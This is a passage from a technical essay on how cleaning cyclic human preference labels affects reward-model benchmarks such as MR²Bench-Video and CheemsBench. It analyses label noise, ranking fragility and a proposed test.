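| Discarded (200) | 102 | 98 |

The filter removed about 39% of the labels that people rejected and about 14% of those they accepted. This raised the share of labels that matched human opinion from about 75% to 81%. The improvement is worthwhile for training data, where losing a fifth of the labels may do little harm.

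An answer key is different because PGED also orders each pair whose edge it deletes, usually in reverse of the original judgment. If people accept half of the deleted judgments, reversing them will be wrong about as often as it is right. Leaving those pairs out, as ELSPR does, seems safer.

Yu and colleagues describe two situations in which AI judges tend to produce cycles. One is a close call, which they compare to a gradient from yellow to orange where neighbouring shades look the same. The other is a conflict between criteria such as rigour, vividness and richness, which can produce a cycle as in May's experiment with marriage partners. Cycles can arise in both situations without the judge making a mistake.

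*Cheems* reports a larger effect for its own training data, CheemsPreference. Filtering out GPT-4o's contradictory judgments raised the overall score from 0.549 to 0.632. But the filter was a reward model trained on human labels, so it also added human judgment, and the improvement can't be credited to removing cycles alone.

### What carries over to crowdworkers

AI judges can cheaply compare every pair in both orders. In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, three judges gave up to six votes on each pair, so PGED could use the vote margins. MR²Bench-Video had too few human judgments per pair for useful margins. Liu and colleagues came closer to that situation by using one verdict per pair, and they found gains of around one point on Arena-Hard.

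On the other hand, a crowd's judgments may contain more errors for cleaning to find. If workers depart from a shared order on about 20% of their votes, cycles will be far more common than with a judge that errs on 2–3% of pairs. Liu and colleagues' simulations suggest that cleaning would still delete mostly errors at the higher rate. But the simulations assume a true order, and much of the disagreement in a crowd comes from people who want different things.

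Shared biases are a problem with both AI judges and crowdworkers. Showing AI judges each pair in both orders offsets their preference for whichever response comes first. A crowdworker who sees a pair only once can't reveal such a preference, but randomising the order stops it from favouring the same response every time.

The clearest gains were on programming problems, where running the code shows whether a response is correct. A benchmark of human preference has no such test. I therefore expect cleaning to help most on questions with a definite answer, such as how many people appear in a video, and least on questions of taste.

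A builder could test this directly with votes already collected. They would set aside a random 10% of the votes, build one answer key from the rest by removing cycles and another by counting votes, and check which key better predicts the votes set aside. For MR²Bench-Video, that would leave about 9,400 votes for testing, enough to measure each key's accuracy with a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. The estimated difference in accuracy would be even more precise, because the keys would agree on most pairs. The test would need no new annotation, but a key that reproduced a bias shared by the whole crowd would also do well on it.

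## How far cleaning changes the ranking of reward models

Correcting random mistakes in a benchmark's labels should widen the gaps between reward models without changing their expected order. Cleaning can change the order if it affects the models unequally or if only a few items separate them. Close results are common. On MR²Bench-Video, ten of 495 questions separate the first system from the sixth. Neither Yang and colleagues nor *Cheems* published scores on uncleaned labels, so any estimate of the effect of cleaning has to come from arithmetic and related experiments.

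### Random errors shrink the gaps

Suppose a reward model agrees with people's true preference on a share *a* of pairs, and the recorded label is wrong on a share *e* (the flip rate), regardless of what the model does. The model scores a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

At a flip rate of 20%, models with true accuracies of 80% and 75% score 68% and 65%. A flip rate of e multiplies the gap between two models by 1 − 2e, so the better model stays ahead on average at any flip rate below one half. Kendall's tau is multiplied by the same factor.

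Smaller gaps take more pairs to detect. The last column below shows how many pairs are needed for the gap to reach twice its standard error, assuming the two models disagree on 20% of pairs.

| Flip rate | Better model | Worse model | Gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 316 |
| 10% | 74% | 70% | 4 points | 496 |
| 20% | 68% | 65% | 3 points | 885 |
| 30% | 62% | 60% | 2 points | 1,996 |

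Cutting the flip rate from 20% to 10% therefore helps about as much as having 1.8 times as many pairs. Cleaning that achieved this would be useful even if the ranking of the models didn't change.

The formula also helps interpret low scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, an open reward model, at 64.2% on PPE Preference. If a random 20% of that benchmark's human votes went against a shared preference, the model's true accuracy would be about 74%.

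### When the errors fall unevenly

The formula assumes that label errors are equally common on the pairs a model gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. But people make more mistakes on close pairs, and this alone can reverse the ranking of two models. In the following example, half of the pairs are close and half are easy, and annotators mislabel 40% of the close pairs and 5% of the easy ones.

| | Close pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
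|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, true labels | 60.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Model Y, true labels | 52.0% | 96.0% | 74.0% |
| Model X, recorded labels | 52.0% | 86.0% | 69.0% |
| Model Y, recorded labels | 50.4% | 91.4% | 70.9% |
| Model X, easy pairs corrected | 52.0% | 90.0% | 71.0% |
| Model Y, easy pairs corrected | 50.4% | 96.0% | 73.2% |

X is the better model, but Y scores higher because label errors on close pairs hide most of X's advantage on those pairs. Cleaning could widen Y's lead, since removing cycles mostly corrects errors on easy pairs, where the responses are far apart in quality. If it corrected every error on the easy pairs and none on the close ones, the lead would grow from 1.9 to 2.2 points.

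Best-of-4 accuracy has a similar weakness. Suppose X picks the best response on 50% of prompts and the second best on 20%, while Y picks the best on 48% and the second best on 40%. If the key swaps the top two responses on a fifth of prompts, X scores 44.0% and Y 46.4%. The errors don't depend on either model's choices, but Y moves ahead because it usually picks the second-best response when it misses the best.

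Label errors can also favour a model that shares a bias with the annotators. Suppose two reward models, X and Y, disagree on 200 of 1,000 pairs, and X is right on 110 of those and Y on 90, so X leads by 2 percentage points. Thirty random label errors among the 200 pairs would reduce its lead to about 1.4 points. But if Y is biased towards long responses, and all thirty errors are pairs where both Y and the annotators wrongly chose the longer response, Y would appear to lead by 4 points.

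A preference for longer responses is a realistic example. *Cheems* found that both its human annotators and GPT-4o tended to favour the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but the humans tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was very large. In the CheemsBench key, preferred responses are slightly shorter on average than rejected ones (about 437 characters against 450), while in the training data labelled by GPT-4o they are 16% longer. A reward model that simply favoured longer responses would probably do better on a key made from labels like GPT-4o's than on the CheemsBench key.

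*VibeVideoBench*, which ranks nine AI agent systems by the videos they make, shows both kinds of error in real data. Its AI judges agreed with people on only 73.3% of individual pairs. Agreement was 63% when the judges' scores for the two videos were close and 86% when they were far apart. Yet the judges' ranking of the nine systems almost matched the human one (Spearman correlation 0.98), evidently because most of the errors cancelled out.

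The rankings differed only in the order of the last two systems. The judges erred in a clear direction on both, preferring GPT-5.6 Sol's videos 16 percentage points more often than people did and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 11 points less often.

### The most that relabelling can do

Reversing the label on a pair changes the difference between two reward models' scores only if the models disagree on that pair. One model then gains a point and the other loses one, so the difference changes by two points. Relabelling a share *q* of the pairs can therefore reverse the order of two models only if their accuracies differ by less than 2*q*.

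This limit rules out very little for MR²Bench-Video. PGED deleted edges on about 15% of all possible pairs. If the same share holds for the 2,970 pairs in the test items, and the final ranking reverses every deleted judgment, the limit is about 30 points, while the fifteen open models in the paper span only 11 points in pairwise accuracy.

The gap between two models would typically change by much less than the limit. If the models disagree on a quarter of the roughly 450 relabelled pairs, and each new label is equally likely to help either one, the change in the gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A change of that size is enough to swap models with close scores, but not to move a model from the bottom of the table to the top.

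Models with similar training should be affected even less. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench use the same base model, directly or indirectly, or have very similar training data. They probably make many of the same mistakes, so changes to the key would mostly raise or lower their scores together. But similar models tend to have similar scores, so even a small change can reorder them.

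### Dropping pairs changes the test

Some benchmark builders drop contested pairs instead of relabelling them. This makes the test easier and can change the ranking even if every original label was correct.

Suppose 75% of a benchmark's pairs are clear and 25% are contested. Reward model X gets 90% of the clear pairs and 65% of the contested ones right, while reward model Y gets 92% and 55%. On the full test, X leads 83.8% to 82.8%. Dropping the contested pairs raises both scores and puts Y ahead, 92% to 90%, because the test now measures only how well a model tells clearly different responses apart.

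Dropping a pair can reduce a model's lead by at most one point, so the limit is q, half the limit for relabelling. If a builder drops pairs without changing the other labels, any change in the ranking depends only on which pairs are dropped. CheemsBench has no strict order for 29% of its pairs, so this choice could matter a lot there.

VibeVideoBench offers a rough comparison of how much a ranking depends on which outputs are counted and on who judges them. Some agent systems failed to deliver a video for many tasks, so VibeVideoBench ranked the systems once on delivered videos only and once with missing videos scored as zero. Six of the 36 pairs of systems changed order between the two rankings. Gemini 4 Argon, which delivered 77% of its videos, was fourth in one and seventh in the other. Replacing human preferences with the AI judges' scores changed the order of only one pair, despite all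 their disagreements on single videos.

Missing videos aren't contested labels. But whether to penalise them, like whether to include close pairs, depends on what the benchmark should measure.

### MR²Bench-Video's close leaderboard

Yang and colleagues tested eighteen systems on the video benchmark. Some are reward models that score responses. Others are general models acting as judges, which compare all six pairs of responses and give each response a score equal to its number of wins. These are the eleven highest best-of-4 scores (the numbers of correct items are arithmetic from the percentages):

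| System | Best-of-4 | Correct items | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B reward model | 50.7% | 251 | 77.4% | 0.550 |
| GPT-5 | 50.1% | 248 | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.9% | 247 | 77.8% | 0.592 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.7% | 246 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.1% | 243 | – | – |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 48.7% | 241 | 74.0% | 0.491 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47.9% | 237 | 75.8% | 0.538 |
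| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.7% | 236 | 77.2% | 0.563 |
| InternVL3-78B | 47.7% | 236 | 76.7% | 0.553 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B reward model | 47.5% | 235 | 73.8% | 0.482 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 46.7% | 231 | 74.4% | 0.499 |

With 495 items and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points either way. All eleven systems score within 4 points of the top system. Yang and colleagues' own reward model leads GPT-5 by three items, and changing which response is labeled best on two items could reverse their order.

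The order also depends on the measure. By Kendall's tau, Qwen3-VL-32B comes first among the open models and the Molmo2-4B reward model fourth.

Part of this difference probably comes from ties. Without ties, a pairwise accuracy of 77.8% would correspond to a tau of 0.556, but Qwen3-VL-32B has 0.592. A judge whose verdicts on four responses contain a cycle always gives at least two of them the same number of wins. If pairwise accuracy counts such ties as misses and tau partly excludes them, tau makes a judge with many cycles look better than pairwise accuracy does. R1-Reward, a generative reward model further down the table, has the largest discrepancy, with a pairwise accuracy of 68.4% and a tau of 0.496. Cleaning the human votes wouldn't remove these cycles, because they are in the judges' verdicts.

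Other details of the test can change scores by about as much as the gaps between the top models. When Yang and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-32B all four responses at once instead of in pairs, it scored 50.9%, slightly above their reward model. Gemini 3 Flash, which is missing from the main comparison, scored 52.3% with pairwise judging. The paper also reports a second best-of-4 score for InternVL3-78B, 49.5%, which would move the model up to fifth, but doesn't explain why the two scores differ.

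How the software breaks ties could also change the ranking of the top systems. By the earlier rough estimate, the judgments leave the top two responses unordered in about 22% of items. A different tie-break would swap them in about half of those, or 54 items. If two models choose different responses on 40% of these items, the gap between them would typically change by about six items, or a little over one point, which is twice the lead over GPT-5.

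Cleaning is much less likely to reverse some of the paper's other results. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of the Molmo2-4B reward model on the same data. The version that sees all the responses together got 47.1%, and the one that scores each response separately got 37.6%, a difference of 47 items. To reverse their order, cleaning would have to change the best response on at least 24 items, each time in favour of the lower-ranked version.

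### CheemsBench's scores and what they predict

CheemsBench's overall score is the average of pairwise accuracy and exact match on the benchmark's two halves. CheemsRM, the CheemsBench team's own reward model, has the highest score at 0.657, followed by Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B at 0.535.

CheemsRM's 12-point lead is far too large to be sampling error. But some of its training labels came from annotators who followed the same procedure as the benchmark's annotators, so it may have learned their standards. It was also trained on much more Chinese data than most of the other models. On RewardBench, an English benchmark, it scores slightly lower than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (0.919 against 0.938).

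Further down the ranking, eleven systems have overall scores between 0.479 and 0.493, a spread that sampling error could largely explain. GPT-4o's accuracy on open-source prompts is 64.0% in one table and 72.7% in another, although both list its overall score as 0.457. Only the first table's figures average to that score.

Exact match is especially sensitive to label errors because each prompt has about seven strict pairs. If 5% of labels were wrong at random, about 70% of prompts would have all seven labels correct. A perfect reward model would then score 95% on pairwise accuracy but only 70% on exact match. Including exact match in the overall score makes that score more sensitive to the quality of cleaning.

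The best evidence that the CheemsBench ranking is useful comes from the best-of-32 tests described earlier, in which its human labels predicted the reward models' results better than GPT-4o's labels or two other benchmarks, RewardBench and RMB, did. In one test, people judged whether each response was better than a fixed baseline, and the researchers ranked the reward models by win rate. GPT-4o judged the other two tests, which used MT-bench and its Chinese version.

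The paper shows the Spearman correlations only as a bar chart, with an axis from 0.2 to 0.8 and no confidence intervals. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.43 to 0.86, and small differences between the bars could therefore be due to chance.

The human labels predicted GPT-4o's verdicts on the MT-bench tests better than GPT-4o's own labels did. This fits with GPT-4o's labels being noisier, as does their higher conflict ratio. The experiment didn't test merging cycles, though.

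### How few votes can change a ranking

Deleting very few votes can change the top of a leaderboard. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* for leaderboards that fit a Bradley–Terry model to votes between language models. For two neighbouring models, their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the Bradley–Terry model to check whether the order has changed. Refitting confirms the reversals they report, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also reverse the order.

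| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

By the same standard, dropping four of MR²Bench-Video's 495 items (0.8%) would put GPT-5 ahead of the Molmo2-4B reward model.

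Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it has expert annotators and carefully designed questions. The size of the gaps between scores probably matters too. MT-bench compares only six models, and they found that rankings are harder to change when scores are further apart. They didn't find that human votes were consistently more or less fragile than AI votes.

Their test looks for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and dropping the same number at random would almost never have this effect. The two decisive Chatbot Arena votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it above GPT-4-0125-preview. Cleaning isn't random, and a method that deletes votes contradicting the overall order would probably delete upsets like these. That would help whichever model had more of these losses, whether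 the voters had made a mistake or the weaker model had given the better answer.

Purely random noise can also change the ranking when models are close. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 case study by Zhao and colleagues, in which replacing 10% of Chatbot Arena votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks.

These studies rank language models, whose estimated strengths depend on the whole network of votes. A reward model's accuracy is simpler because each label affects only the score on its own item, but the lesson about close scores still applies.

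Choosing a different benchmark can change the ranking much more than cleaning does. In the comparison in Skywork-Reward-V2, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B beats GPT-4o by 8.4 points on RewardBench but loses to it by 3.5 points on PPE Preference. Skywork-Reward-V2 also found that raising a model's RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 didn't consistently improve its results on other benchmarks.

### The missing test

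To measure the effect of cleaning directly, a researcher would score the same reward models on several answer keys made from the same human votes. MR²Bench-Video would be a good place to start because eighteen systems have already judged its items. Their stored answers could be scored again without running any model. These are the keys worth comparing:

| Answer key | Treatment of a contested pair | What it would show |
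|---|---|---|
| Raw votes | keep the majority verdict | the ranking before cleaning |
| Deleted edges, pairs dropped | leave the pair out | the effect of an easier test |
| Deleted edges, pairs reordered | use the order from the cleaned graph | the effect of relabelling |
| Merged cycles | declare a tie | the effect of a coarser key |
| Random deletion | drop as many pairs at random | how much rankings move by chance |
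| New votes | use the majority of new annotators | whether the changes were corrections |

Pairwise accuracy should be the main measure, since raw votes that form a cycle may leave no single best response. For best-of-4 accuracy, the researcher could use only the items where one response beat the other three in the raw votes, and score every key on those items.

The main expense is the new votes, since nine on each of the 2,970 test pairs would take about 26,700 judgments, or 28% of the original number. If single votes are wrong at random 22% of the time, a majority of nine is wrong only about 3% of the time. The researcher could save money by skipping pairs on which all the reward models agree, because those can't affect the ranking.

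More votes wouldn't correct a bias that the new annotators share with the old ones, so the new annotators should get stricter instructions. Skywork-Reward-V2 describes a suitable approach, which its team used for training data. Its annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have code executed before judging whether it was correct. For questions about videos, the new annotators could be required to note the moment that supports their choice.

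Comparing the leaderboards by eye would be misleading when only three items separate first place from second. A bootstrap would show which changes are larger than chance alone would produce. Each of several thousand repetitions draws 495 questions at random from the original 495, with repeats allowed, and scores every reward model on every key. The range of results gives an interval for each change in the gap between two models. The bootstrap has to draw whole questions rather than individual pairs, because the six pairs within a question share the same responses.

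A second bootstrap should resample annotators instead of questions, then rebuild and clean the graphs for each sample. During cleaning, one changed vote can change several labels, and the first bootstrap doesn't measure this effect because it keeps the answer key fixed.

Even this test would have limited precision. If a new key changed the best response on about 54 items, as in the tie-break example, the change in the gap between two models would have a standard error of more than one point. A systematic effect would have to exceed about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from noise. CheemsBench has five times as many prompts, so the same test there could detect effects less than half that size.

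Cleaning has improved the benchmark if the cleaned answer key agrees with the new votes more often than the uncleaned key does, and if its ranking better predicts how people judge the responses each reward model picks. A change in the ranking alone wouldn't show this. Yang and colleagues promised to release their benchmark data, but the comparison would also need the raw votes, with anonymous annotator IDs.
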